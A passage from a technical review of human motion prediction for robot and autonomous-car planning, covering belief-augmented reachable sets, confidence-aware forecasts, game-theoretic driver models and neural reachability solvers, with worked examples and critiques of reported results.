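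Some forecasts passed through obstacles because the model measures straight-line distances to the goal. The robot may therefore avoid places where nobody can walk and overlook the route people would take around the obstacle. Lu and colleagues plan to account for obstacles in the scoring, using methods from reachability analysis.

To address the near-misses, the researchers suggest adding a tracking error bound such as FaSTrack's. This would help if the robot had strayed from its planned path, but not with model mismatch, when a person goes somewhere the forecast gave a low probability. The high threshold and the maximum over people may also have contributed, although the researchers don't mention either as a cause.

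The people often adjusted their movements to the robot, which may explain some of the safe passes. A customer looking at a shelf in a shop might not step aside.

Lu and colleagues don't report how many near-misses there were, how close the robot came to people or how often people gave way. They observed that the robot reacted faster in the second experiment than in the first, but the experiments also differed in planner, number of people and number of goals. The most direct test of fast prediction would keep these the same and slow the forecasts to about four per second, roughly what compiled CPU code achieved at ten steps. If the robot then came closer to people, the GPU's faster forecasts would have made it safer.

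## Predicting a set of reachable positions instead of probabilities

A faster forecast is of little use if the model gives almost no probability to the place where the person is going. Lowering $\beta$ widens the forecast, but someone walking purposefully to a door that isn't on the model's list of goals can still get beyond the predicted area, because random steps spread out only with the square root of time. Bansal and colleagues rely less on the model's exact probabilities. Their predictor discards the next actions that are unlikely under the model and treats the rest alike. It then computes every position the person could reach with the remaining actions, and the robot plans a path that avoids all of them.

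### Moving the belief along with the person

In their main example, a wheeled robot crosses a room where a person is walking at a constant speed $v$. Her action $u$ is her heading. The robot's list has two goals, and $b$ is the probability it gives to the left one. The model has no $\beta$. For each goal, her heading follows a bell curve centred on the direction of that goal, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of $\pi/4$, or 45 degrees. Averaging over the two goals gives the density of each heading:

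$$p(u \mid z) = b\, \mathcal{N}(u; \mu_L, \sigma^2) + (1-b)\, \mathcal{N}(u; \mu_R, \sigma^2) .$$

Here $\mu_L$ and $\mu_R$ are the directions of the left and right goals, and $z = (h_x, h_y, b)$ is a joint state that combines her position with the robot's belief. The forecasts in the earlier sections keep the belief fixed until the robot makes a real observation. Bansal and colleagues let it change within the forecast, so each action she might take moves both her position and the belief:

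$$\dot h_x = v \cos u, \qquad \dot h_y = v \sin u, \qquad \dot b = \gamma\,\big(b_{+}(u) - b\big) + k(b) .$$

Here $b_{+}(u)$ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the robot observes heading $u$, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which observations arrive. The term $k(b)$ allows for people who change their minds. It is zero in the example, so the person keeps the same goal.

Suppose the goals are 45 degrees to either side of straight ahead and the robot considers them equally likely. If the person walks directly toward the left goal, one application of Bayes' rule raises $b$ from 50% to 88%. If she walks straight ahead, $b$ stays at 50%, because that heading is 45 degrees away from the direction of each goal.

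Bajcsy explains in her dissertation why the predictor has to update its belief along each predicted path. If it applied the present belief to every future step, it would in effect let the person pick a new goal each time. It would then allow a path that goes directly towards the left goal for a while and then directly towards the right one, even though each step to the left makes the right goal less plausible. With an updated belief at each step, the predictor can rule out the late turn.

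### The threshold δ

At each joint state, the predictor allows the headings whose density is at least $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{U}_\delta(z) = \{\, u : p(u \mid z) \geq \delta \,\} .$$

The table shows the densities in the example, per radian, before and after the belief has moved towards the left goal.

| Heading | b = 50% | b = 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 90° to the left | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| To the left goal | 0.29 | 0.46 |
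| Straight ahead | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| To the right goal | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 90° to the right | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Straight back | 0.006 | 0.006 |

With $\delta$ at 0.2 and belief split evenly between the two goals, the predicted set includes movement toward either goal or anywhere between them, but excludes turning back. When the belief in the left goal is 88%, the set also excludes movement toward the right goal.

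This rule turns a stochastic problem into a deterministic one. A stochastic forecast has to store a probability for every joint state and add up the contributions of all the routes that lead there. With a set of allowed actions, the program only has to determine whether any sequence of them leads there. It starts with the present joint state, applies every allowed action for a short time, collects the resulting joint states and repeats. Bansal and colleagues call the result $\mathcal{V}_\delta(\tau)$ a belief augmented forward reachable set. They compute it in continuous time with existing software for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The planner needs only positions, so the program finally drops the belief:

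$$\mathcal{K}_\delta(\tau) = \{\, x : (x, b) \in \mathcal{V}_\delta(\tau) \ \text{for some } b \,\} .$$

The choice of $\delta$ determines how cautious the robot is. For the even belief in the example, the allowed headings are:

| δ | Allowed headings, measured from straight ahead |
|---|---|
| 0 | All |
| 0.1 | Up to 107° to either side |
| 0.2 | Up to 78° |
| 0.3 | Up to 35° |
| 0.32 | None |

When $\delta$ is zero, the predictor excludes nothing and produces the full forward reachable set. As $\delta$ rises, the set shrinks towards the area where a Bayesian forecast places most of the probability. Bansal and colleagues warn that too high a value makes the predictor overly optimistic. In this example, 0.3 is already too high, because the predictor then excludes the direct routes to both goals it considers.

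### A goal midway between the two on the list

When the simulated person walked to a goal midway between the two listed goals, the robot that planned with a Bayesian forecast collided with her, but the robot that avoided the reachable set passed her safely.

Straight ahead is the most likely single heading in the table, but the Bayesian forecast still fails here over several steps because it assumes that she is walking to one of the two goals and that her errors are independent. A straight walk between the goals is 45 degrees away from the direction of either goal at every step, always to the same side. If the goals are far enough away that their directions stay about the same, 18 such steps have roughly 1/4,000 of the probability density of 18 steps directly toward a goal.

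At 0.6 metres per second, she covers 1.2 metres in two seconds. After 18 steps, the forecast for the left goal is centred 88 centimetres along the line to that goal. She is actually 85 centimetres to the side of that line, about five standard deviations away.

The reachable set includes every position the person can get to through a series of allowed steps, without multiplying the probability densities of those steps. A step straight ahead passes the density threshold of 0.2 and leaves the belief evenly split, so the same step is allowed again next time. A position eighteen such steps away is therefore included in the set, just like a position one step away.

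With $\delta$ at 0.2, this protection doesn't last for the whole walk. If the goals start 4 metres ahead and 4 metres to either side, they are more than 61 degrees off her path once she has walked 1.8 metres. The density of straight ahead then falls below 0.2, and the predictor discards the heading she is following. With $\delta$ at 0.02, the predictor would keep that heading until she reached the midpoint.

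Bansal and colleagues also tested this case with a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, and a human participant. A motion-capture system measured the person's position 200 times per second. The robot's destination was behind the person's starting point, so the two had to pass each other. With the full forward reachable set, the robot swerved so far that it left the test area. The Bayesian forecast led to a collision. With the restricted set, the robot corrected its course early and reached its destination. Bajcsy describes the comparison in more detail.

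The model allowed the robot speeds up to 0.6 metres per second, about the same as the speed assumed for the person. This is a more favourable match than the quadcopter had with a person walking four times as fast. The researchers report no distances or number of runs, so the test shows that the failure can occur on real hardware and that the set can prevent it, but not how often either happens.

Some recent planners still rely on a fixed list of goals. *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026) presents a planner for a robot that intercepts a moving target in a crowd. For each nearby person, the planner starts with equal probabilities over a finite list of goals and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule.

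### Other unknown goals and obstacles

Bajcsy, Bansal, Ratner, Tomlin and Dragan tested more cases in a follow-up, *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (2020), which Bajcsy adapted as a chapter of her dissertation. They scored each predictor on accuracy and conservatism. A forecast counted as accurate if it contained the person's actual position at every moment it covered, and its conservatism was the share of the full forward reachable set it occupied. Predicting the full set scores 100% on both, so a good predictor needs high accuracy and low conservatism.

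Both the Bayesian predictor and the set predictor had two goals on their list and assumed heading noise of 45 degrees. The set predictor used a $\delta$ of 0.02. In one test, simulated people walked to a listed goal from seven starting positions at each of five noise levels, from none to completely random. The set predictor was accurate at all five levels. Its forecasts occupied about 45% of the full set, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian forecasts.

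The researchers then simulated walks to seven unlisted goals and around seven unseen obstacles. The Bayesian predictor became less accurate as the walks became less likely under the model, while the set predictor remained relatively accurate. In one obstacle case, the person was walking to one listed goal, but her detour led the robot to assign increasing probability to the other. The Bayesian forecast moved towards the wrong goal, but the reachable set still contained her actual path.

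These results favour the set predictor, but part of its advantage may come from predicting a larger area. A Bayesian forecast would also become larger and more accurate if the planner also avoided less probable positions. Comparing the two at equal area would show whether the set predictor is still more accurate.

The larger area has a drawback too. For someone walking at 1 metre per second, the full set covers 28 square metres after three seconds, and 45 percent of that is 12.7 square metres, almost the floor area of the room in the quadcopter example.

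### When the set contains the person

Bansal and colleagues state a condition under which the set is safe to rely on. Let $\lambda^*$ be the person's real goal, which need not be on the list. Every action that is likely given her real goal must also be likely under the robot's belief:

$$p(u \mid x; \lambda^*) \geq \delta \ \Longrightarrow\ p(u \mid z) \geq \delta \quad \text{for all } u .$$

The reachable set then contains every position she can reach through a sequence of sufficiently likely actions. They say this can be shown but don't give the proof. The condition is weaker than requiring the right model, because the robot's densities can be wrong as long as they fall on the right side of $\delta$.

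The midway goal meets the condition at the start. If the person aims for it with the same 45-degree noise, the headings with a density of at least 0.2 lie within 61 degrees of straight ahead. The robot allows headings up to 78 degrees.

Bansal and colleagues state the condition for the belief at the time of the forecast, but the belief changes as the person acts. Suppose she takes two steps of equal length, one 45 degrees to the left and then one 45 degrees to the right. Both have a density of 0.31 given her real goal. But if the robot updates its belief fully after the left step, the right step has a density of only 0.12 in the forecast, so the predictor discards it. The same happens if she steps right first, and no other pair of steps ends in the same place. The set therefore leaves out a position that the condition seems to guarantee. The gap is less than one step long here, but a sound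 guarantee would require the condition to hold at every joint state along the way.

The condition fails when the model gives a low probability to what the person actually does. Suppose she turns round because her goal is behind her. Heading straight back has a density of 0.51 given that goal, but only 0.006 under the robot's belief. Because 0.006 is below $\delta = 0.2$, her first step takes her outside the predicted set.

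New observations don't correct the mistake. Walking directly away from both goals fits each of them equally badly, so the robot still gives each goal a 50% probability, and its forecasts keep leaving out the floor she is about to cross. A robot that also estimated its confidence would at least detect that neither goal explains her motion.

Bajcsy suggests combining the set predictor with an online confidence estimate in future work. Each method could compensate for the other's weaknesses. When confidence in the model is zero, every heading has the same density, $1/2\pi$ (about 0.159) per radian. With $\delta$ below that value, the predictor would allow every heading and produce the full forward reachable set, which a purposeful walker can't leave.

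The designer would have to choose $\delta$ carefully. If $\delta$ were 0.2 and the model had no confidence, no heading would be allowed. The predicted set would then be empty, and the planner would treat the whole floor as free just when the model had failed completely.

### How long recognition takes

Because the joint state includes the belief, Bansal and colleagues could also calculate their recognition times of 3.2 and 11.2 seconds. In that example, the robot's belief that a person is walking straight rather than in random directions has to rise from 10% to 90%. In the model, the heading of a person walking straight has noise of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and the calculation allows any heading whose probability density for that person is at least 0.3.

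The program looks for the sequences of allowed headings that raise the belief fastest and slowest. In the most informative sequence, the person goes straight ahead, and in the least informative one, they keep as far off that line as $\delta$ permits.

Bayes' rule explains the difference. For the probability of straight walking to rise from 10% to 90%, its odds must grow by a factor of 81. A heading of exactly straight ahead has a density of 3.99 for a straight walker and 0.159 for a random one, so observing it multiplies the odds by 25, and two such observations are enough. A heading at the edge of the allowed range multiplies the odds by only 1.9, so the robot needs seven. At one observation every 1.6 seconds, two observations would take 3.2 seconds and seven would take 11.2.

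The paper gives the least informative heading as 15 degrees, but with this noise the density already falls to 0.3 at 13 degrees. The difference matters because both explanations fit equally well at 14.5 degrees, so a person who kept to that angle would never change the robot's belief. At 15 degrees, the robot would become less sure that she was walking straight. The 11.2-second limit therefore exists only because $\delta$ excludes such headings, and there would be no limit if $\delta$ were 0.15.

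There is also no limit on how long it can take to recognise that a person is moving at random if the calculation allows her every heading, since she may happen to walk straight. This matters because a robot that guards against both possibilities has to wait for the longer of the two worst-case times. The formula in the 2020 paper uses the shorter time, which is probably a mistake, since *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* uses the longer one.

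### Treating learning as a system in motion

*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, by Bajcsy, Siththaranjan, Tomlin and Dragan, extends the calculation to other learning algorithms. An algorithm that updates an estimate $\hat\theta$ after each observation follows a rule

$$\hat\theta^{\,t+\Delta t} = f_L(\hat\theta^{\,t}, x^t, u^t) .$$

The rule for updating the estimate has the same form as a rule for a vehicle's motion, with the estimate in place of the vehicle's position and the person's actions in place of the steering. The researchers can therefore ask which estimates the algorithm could reach, and how soon, just as they would ask where a car could go.

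They choose a function $\ell(z)$ that is zero or negative when the estimate is close enough to its target, for instance when the belief in the correct goal is at least 90%. Working backwards in time, the program computes

$$V^t(z) = \min\Big\{ \ell(z),\ \min_{u} V^{t+\Delta t}\big(f(z,u)\big) \Big\} ,$$

where $f$ moves the person and the estimate together. A negative value means that some sequence of actions brings the estimate to the target in the time left. The smallest amount of time for which this is true is the best-case time to learn. For the worst case, the researchers replace the minimum over $u$ with a maximum, as if the person wanted to hide her intentions. The paper contains no general theorem about how fast robots learn. It computes these times for particular models, and they hold only if the person's actions stay within the allowed set.

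In one application, an autonomous car is about to turn left at an intersection while a human-driven car approaches from the opposite direction. The other driver may go straight or turn left. A contingency planner prepares a shared initial path that is safe in both cases, followed by a separate branch for each. The plan is safe only if the car has determined which branch to take by the time it reaches the fork.

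The researchers compared three versions in simulation, varying the cars' initial speeds, the driver's goal and the initial belief. One version guarded against both cases throughout, one branched after 0.33 seconds, and one branched at the calculated worst-case time. The distances in the table are averages, and a negative distance means the cars overlapped.

| Planner | Initial belief | Distance left to the goal | Closest distance between the cars |
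|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both throughout | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Uniform | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Branches at worst-case time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| Branches at worst-case time | Uniform | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Branches at worst-case time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

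When the autonomous car waited for the worst-case time, the distance between the cars was about the same whether the initial belief was right or wrong. It still got closer to its goal than when it guarded against both cases throughout. The early branch failed because the car had made only three or four observations by then.

The averages don't show how many runs ended in a collision. The worst-case planner's closest distances had standard deviations of 0.77 to 0.88 metres, larger than their averages, so some of its runs may also have ended in overlap. The researchers present the early branch as an example of an uninformed choice. A planner that always branched after one second would have been a stronger baseline. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) takes another approach to the same kind of planning, using reachable sets that the vehicle learns online.

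A second application is confidence-aware prediction itself. In a bookstore, the paper's best-case times for detecting a failing model ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person stood. The robot made an observation every 0.45 seconds, so detection took two to six observations at best. A person moving at 0.6 metres per second covers 0.5 to 1.6 metres in that time.

Detection was fast near the door that the robot expected the person to walk to, because there she could walk directly away from it. It was slow in a cramped corner, where every step that avoided the shelves was also consistent with walking to the door. Detection also took longer when the robot began with high confidence in its model. The researchers advise designers to make robots more cautious in confined parts of a room, which is good advice because those parts also leave less room to dodge.

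The same calculation produces the walks that reveal or conceal a goal most effectively. In a simulated living room with two possible goals, the person who wanted to reveal her goal moved sideways early, towards the side it was on, instead of taking the most efficient path. The person who wanted to mislead the robot zigzagged, a more elaborate version of walking between two goals that keeps both plausible for as long as possible.

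In the last test, the robot learned by gradient descent, which adjusts an estimate slightly after each observation. It had to learn a weight $w$, which describes how much a person cares about avoiding obstacles compared with reaching her goal. If the estimate started at 0.9, the robot needed at least 4.7 seconds to learn that the true value was 0.1. If it started at 0.25, the robot could learn any other value in less than 2.2 seconds. Obstacles blocked the direct path to the goal in this room, so even a person who cared mainly about the goal had to walk around them at first, and her early steps were weak evidence against a high initial estimate. These times are also best-case, but they can help a designer choose an initial estimate.

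### The cost of a grid over beliefs

Adding the belief to the state makes the calculation expensive. A belief over $m$ goals has $m - 1$ independent probabilities, and each needs its own dimension on the grid. With 50 grid points per dimension and two dimensions for the person's position, the size grows as follows:

| Goals on the list | Dimensions | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 125,000 |
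| 3 | 4 | 6.25 million |
| 4 | 5 | 312.5 million |
| 5 | 6 | 15.6 billion |

Some of these points represent impossible beliefs, whose probabilities add up to more than one, but skipping them doesn't stop the growth. In a reachability calculation, the GPU predictor's joint belief of 105 numbers would add 104 dimensions to the grid.

According to Bajcsy, the set predictor can take less computation than a Bayesian one when people change their minds during the forecast. The Bayesian predictor in the follow-up lists every sequence of goals a person might have. Two goals and 11 time steps give 2,048 sequences, and in practice the researchers couldn't forecast more than 1.8 seconds ahead. The set predictor's computation time grows only linearly with the length of the forecast.

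The Bayesian predictor doesn't have to list the sequences, however. In this model, the person's next move depends only on her present position and goal, and her next goal depends only on her present one. A program can therefore store one probability for each combination of position $x$ and goal $g$ and update it at every step:

$$P(x', g') = \sum_{x,\,g} P(g' \mid g)\, P(x' \mid x, g)\, P(x, g) .$$

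The computation time of this method also grows linearly with the length of the forecast, and the method doesn't need another dimension for each additional goal. The reason to use the set predictor is therefore its behaviour when the model is wrong, not its speed.

Das and Ornik avoid large reachability calculations by limiting them to one direction. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026) instead does the most demanding calculations offline. Its robot navigates among people without forecasting their motion, looking up precomputed values in a table at each step of the search. This is fast, but without forecasts the robot can't use a person's recent steps to narrow down where she is going.

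*Deception Game* (2023) keeps the belief in the joint state and replaces the grid with a neural network. It trains the robot's policy by reinforcement learning against an opponent that tries to cause a failure. The opponent may try to mislead the robot, but only through actions that are plausible given its past behaviour. The policy takes both the physical state and the belief as inputs, so the robot can account for what it will learn later when it chooses an action. The safety analysis still assumes that the opponent stays within the limits the robot has inferred. A person who turns round when the robot has ruled that out would also break this assumption.

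## Drivers who react to the robot, and learned predictors

Most of the predictors described so far assume that people move as if the robot weren't there. This is fairly harmless for a small quadcopter in a room, which can plan to stay out of everyone's way, but a car that has to merge into traffic needs somebody to let it in. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that drivers typically adjust their speed in response to a merging vehicle. A model that leaves out the robot can't explain this response.

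### Why a considerate driver looks irrational

Suppose a driver on the main road can either keep her speed or brake, and a robot car is moving into the gap ahead of her. A model that ignores the robot scores only her progress, so braking scores lower than keeping her speed, say by one unit. A model that includes the robot also counts the risk of hitting it, so braking scores one unit higher. The table applies the noisily rational formula to both models, starting with three equally likely values of $\beta$.

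| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking, robot left out | 48% | 27% | about 2 in a billion |
| Belief after she brakes | 64% | 36% | practically zero |
| Probability of braking, robot included | 52% | 73% | practically 100% |
| Belief after she brakes | 23% | 32% | 44% |

If the model of a driver leaves out the robot, the robot loses confidence in its predictions when she reacts to it by braking, even though her braking isn't erratic. The robot then plans for everything she might do, including accelerating into the gap, and gives up the merge.

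SCAFFOLD deliberately relies on a similar drop in confidence to keep robots away from pedestrians who are dodging one another. The robot is a bystander there and can wait. In the merging example, however, the robot caused the driver to brake, and the drop in confidence keeps it out of the space the driver has just made for it.

One remedy is to learn from people reacting to a robot. In *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, Shih (2019) used data from eight people who steered a simulated vehicle around an autonomous one. She learned limits on a person's likely controls and turned these into nested reachable sets, which captured the vehicles' paths with probabilities from 0.75 to 1. But a new driver may not behave like those eight, so the robot also needs a way to detect when the learned limits don't apply.

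### Inferring who gives way

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) combines a model of how the driver reacts to the robot with a running check of that model. Both are used in a safety monitor, which leaves the planner in charge until a collision is nearly unavoidable and then takes over the controls.

Their model is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses a course of action first, allowing for how a follower will respond. The driver may have either role. If she is the follower, she takes the robot's planned trajectory $u_R$ as given and chooses her own trajectory $u_H$ with probability

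$$P(u_H \mid x, u_R; \beta) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\, u_H,\, u_R)} .$$

If she is the leader, she expects the robot to make its best response $u_R^*$ to whatever she does:

$$P(u_H \mid x; \beta) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\, u_H,\, u_R^*(x, u_H))} .$$

The reward $R_H$ combines speed, comfort, keeping to the lane, progress and avoiding collisions. The researchers learned the weights from recorded driving.

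The robot infers two hidden states, the driver's role $\lambda$ and the model confidence $\beta$. It keeps a joint belief over the six combinations of two roles and three values of $\beta$ (0.1, 1 and 20). After each observation, it updates this belief with Bayes' rule, using both cars' most recent driving. If the driver's behavior fits neither role, the belief shifts towards $\beta = 0.1$ for both roles.

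To turn this belief into a safety check, the robot averages the trajectory probabilities over the six combinations and discards every trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less. It then finds the lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate in the remaining trajectories. The monitor guards against any sequence of controls within those limits. This is more cautious than guarding against only the remaining trajectories, because it includes sequences of controls that none of them contain.

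A Hamilton-Jacobi calculation uses the limits to find the backward reachable tube, the set of joint states from which the driver could force a collision within the next two seconds whatever the robot did. Tian and colleagues computed tubes for different limits in advance, and the robot looks up the one it needs.

The effect on a merge can be large. Suppose both cars are travelling at the same speed and the robot holds its speed. A driver who can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared gains 8 metres on the robot in two seconds. If she brakes at 1 metre per second squared or more in all the remaining trajectories, she falls back by at least 2 metres. The robot therefore needs 10 metres less room.

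This model also avoids a weakness of the pedestrian forecasts, whose random steps largely cancel out at $\beta = 0$. It assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, so at $\beta = 0$ two seconds of hard acceleration are as likely as any other sampled trajectory. Low confidence therefore brings back the extreme manoeuvres, provided the threshold is low enough. The program can only score a finite sample of trajectories, and if it sampled 2,000 equally likely ones, each would have a probability of 0.0005 and the threshold would discard them all.

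### Simulated drivers and recorded traffic

Tian and colleagues tested the monitor on merging into a roundabout and changing lanes on a highway. One simulated driver played the game rationally, one played it with noise, and a distracted one held its controls constant whatever the robot did. The baseline monitor always used the full tube, which covers every control the driver could physically apply. The table shows how often each monitor overrode the planner, apparently as a percentage of time steps, averaged over 20 interactions.

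| Driver | Roundabout, full tube | Roundabout, restricted tube | Highway, full tube | Highway, restricted tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with noise | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

No collisions occurred with either monitor, but this is weak evidence because each was tested in only 40 interactions with each type of driver. With the driver who followed the game, the restricted tube raised the robot's reward by 28% at the roundabout and 24% on the highway. With the distracted driver it made almost no difference, as intended, because the robot should then go back to guarding against nearly everything the driver could do.

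The researchers then removed one part of the model at a time. Without $\beta$, the robot inferred the driver's role but always relied on the game, and it collided with the distracted driver in 25% of the roundabout interactions. The safety controller was active only 11.3% of the time, because the tube was too small to show the danger.

The other ablation tests the merging argument. The robot estimated $\beta$ but used a model in which the driver ignores the robot, as Fisac and colleagues do for pedestrians. Its confidence stayed low even though the driver was behaving rationally by following the game. The robot never collided, but its safety controller was active 24.7% of the time, slightly more than with the full tube and over five times as much as with the game model. Estimating confidence gained the robot nothing because the model it was checking left out the reason for the driver's behaviour.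 The comparison favours the game model, since the simulated driver followed exactly that model.

In a harder test using recorded traffic, the researchers replayed 200 pairs of interacting cars from a driving dataset, with one car in each pair labelled as the robot. They compared the full and restricted tubes with the smallest tube their method could have produced, based on the controls the other driver actually used in the next two seconds. The restricted tube was much closer to that minimum than the full tube and flagged fewer interactions as unsafe. Even the smallest tube was more cautious than the human drivers, who crossed its boundary in some recordings.

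The restricted tube's larger average size doesn't show that it preserves safety, though the researchers take it as a sign that it does. If one tube is 50% too large and another is 10% too small, they are 20% too large on average, but the small one still leaves the robot exposed. A better measure would be how often the real driver's controls went outside the predicted limits. The reward weights also came from the same dataset as the 200 pairs, so the test provides little evidence about drivers elsewhere.

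Modelling real drivers seems to require a $\beta$ that changes during an encounter. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) fitted rationality to recorded left turns as a function of distance from the point where the two paths cross. One vehicle's rationality rose as it approached that point, and the other's peaked 12 metres away. These are averages fitted after the event, but a robot that fixed $\beta$ at the start of a turn would miss such changes.

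### When the driver stops giving way

The tube protects the robot only while the driver's controls stay within the limits. If she accelerates harder than the limits allow, she may be able to force a collision from a state that the monitor still reports as safe. The collision rate was 25% when the robot never corrected the limits.

The robot uses $\beta$ to correct them, but only after it has seen the driver depart from the model. Suppose she has been making room and the robot moves in 3 metres ahead of her at the same speed, behind another car that prevents it from speeding up. If she then accelerates at 4 metres per second squared, she reaches it in 1.2 seconds. If the robot relies on the last two seconds of her driving, 0.8 seconds of that window still show her making room at impact. The monitor may switch to the full tube before then, but the robot is already inside it, and no manoeuvre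 is guaranteed to avoid a collision. The simulated distracted driver was easier to handle because his driving never raised the robot's confidence in the model.

### Making confidence part of the reachable tube

A collection of precomputed tubes has gaps between its entries, and it becomes impractical when the limits on a driver's controls depend on many quantities that the robot learns only on the road. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) propose treating these quantities as virtual states, which have values like a position or a speed but stay constant during the calculation. Engineers solve one large reachability problem in advance, and the robot then inserts the current values to get the tube for current conditions.

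Their example is a vehicle evading a pursuer. An engine failure halved its maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second, which enlarged the set of unsafe states so that the vehicle was suddenly inside it. The controller that used the updated tube began to evade at once and narrowly avoided a collision, helped by an engine repair a little later. The controller that kept the old tube continued towards its destination and collided. A robot that abruptly loses confidence in a driver is in a similar position. Switching to the larger tube makes the robot start evading sooner, though it can't restore the guarantee.

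Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, apply the idea to confidence in a learned predictor. Trajectron++, a neural network, takes the road layout and the recent movements of nearby cars and predicts a driver's steering rate and acceleration over the next three seconds as bell curves with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It has no list of goals and no reward function, so the noisily rational formula doesn't apply. Nakamura and Bansal instead use $\beta$ to widen the bell curves:

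$$u_H \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu,\ \tfrac{1}{\beta}\Sigma\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{low}} \leq \beta \leq 1 .$$

At $\beta = 1$ the prediction is unchanged. At 0.03, the lowest value used, its standard deviation is 5.8 times as large. This adjustment uses only the network's output, so engineers could apply it to any predictor that produces the same kind of distribution.

The robot assigns probabilities to just two values of $\beta$, 0.03 and 1, and updates them with Bayes' rule. It uses the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities, as the current $\beta$. For example, suppose both start at 50% and the driver's steering is three standard deviations from the prediction. Based on steering alone, the probability of full confidence ($\beta = 1$) falls to 7%, the average falls to about 0.10, and the curve becomes 3.2 times as wide. Averaging makes the robot slow to widen its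 predictions fully. Even when the probability that the predictor is failing reaches 90%, the curve is only 2.8 times as wide, about half the maximum.

A bell curve extends without limit, so the program keeps only its central part. This cutoff serves the same purpose as the threshold $\delta$ on a pedestrian's actions. Nakamura and Bansal keep the middle 7.5% of the probability for each control. Even this narrow range produces a fairly wide tube, because the calculation lets a driver hold an extreme value within it for the whole three seconds. They chose 7.5% because the resulting tubes resembled those produced by random sampling from Trajectron++.

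The same choice limits how cautious the robot can become. At $\beta = 0.03$, the range of controls it keeps covers about 41% of the probability in the network's original curve. Tian and colleagues' monitor goes back to allowing for almost every possible control when its model fails, whereas this one still leaves out controls to which the failing predictor assigned much of its probability. A driver who leaves the range briefly can stay inside the tube, but one who keeps steering harder than the range allows will leave it.

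### A neural network in place of a grid

The virtual states are the steering and acceleration limits that follow from $\beta$ at the start and end of the three seconds, with linear interpolation between them. Together with the driver's state and starting speed, they give the problem 14 dimensions, far too many to solve on a grid.

Nakamura and Bansal therefore use DeepReach, the neural-network solver. It learns a value $V_\theta(x, t; q)$ for state $x$, time $t$ and virtual states $q$, and the tube consists of the points where the value is below zero. Training needs no solved examples. The program draws random points and adjusts the network to reduce two errors. In the notation of Borquez and colleagues, who compute backward from a final time $T$, the combined error is

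$$\big\lVert V_\theta(x,T;q) - \ell(x;q) \big\rVert + w\, \big\lVert \min\{ D_t V_\theta + H,\ \ell(x;q) - V_\theta \} \big\rVert .$$

At time $T$ the value must equal a known function $\ell$, and the first term measures how far the network's output is from $\ell$. The second term measures how much the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at other times. $D_t V_\theta$ is the rate at which the value changes with time, $H$ describes the effect of the best and worst controls, and $w$ balances the two terms. In the pursuit example, training took an hour and a quarter on one graphics card, barely longer than with a fixed turning rate. In the driving example, checking the driver's 14-dimensional tube for a collision took 3.7 milliseconds on average.

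### A U-turn and an ignored stop sign

To test the method, Nakamura and Bansal looked through nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, for situations rare enough to mislead Trajectron++. In one, a driver starts a U-turn from the rightmost lane. In the other, a driver pulls out too early at a stop sign, but the network predicts that she will stay stopped because the cars around her do.

The robot car approaches each intersection at 21 metres per second (76 kilometres per hour). It stays in its lane and brakes if its path over the next three seconds crosses the tube. The baseline is the same car using the network's unmodified predictions.

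| | With confidence estimate | Without |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn: distance to the stop line when braking starts | 52.5 m | 10.5 m |
| U-turn: result | Stops in time, braking at 4.2 m/s² | Collides despite full braking |
| Stop sign: distance to the stop line when braking starts | 47.8 m | 5.8 m |
| Stop sign: result | Stops in time, braking at 4.6 m/s² | Collides despite full braking |

A figure caption gives 37.3 metres for the stop sign, but only 47.8 metres fits the reported braking. The car can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared and needs 22 metres to stop, so both baseline warnings came too late. In the U-turn, the confidence estimate gave the car two extra seconds.

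In both scenes, confidence fell sharply as soon as the driver did something unexpected and recovered once the network's predictions matched her driving. When the researchers varied $\beta_{\text{low}}$ in the U-turn, confidence fell in the same way but took longer to recover at higher values. This is because an action exactly as predicted multiplies the odds of full confidence by $1/\sqrt{\beta_{\text{low}}}$ for each control, which is 5.8 at $\beta_{\text{low}} = 0.03$ but only 3.7 at 0.075.

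These results show that the confidence estimate can keep the car safe when a learned predictor fails, but the researchers chose both scenes to show this and tuned $\beta_{\text{low}}$ by hand until the car was safe in them. A car that always used the widest predictions would have braked at least as early. Estimating confidence should reduce needless stops, but that benefit would only appear in ordinary scenes where the predictor works. The researchers leave drivers who respond to the robot for future work.

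### When the learned tube is wrong

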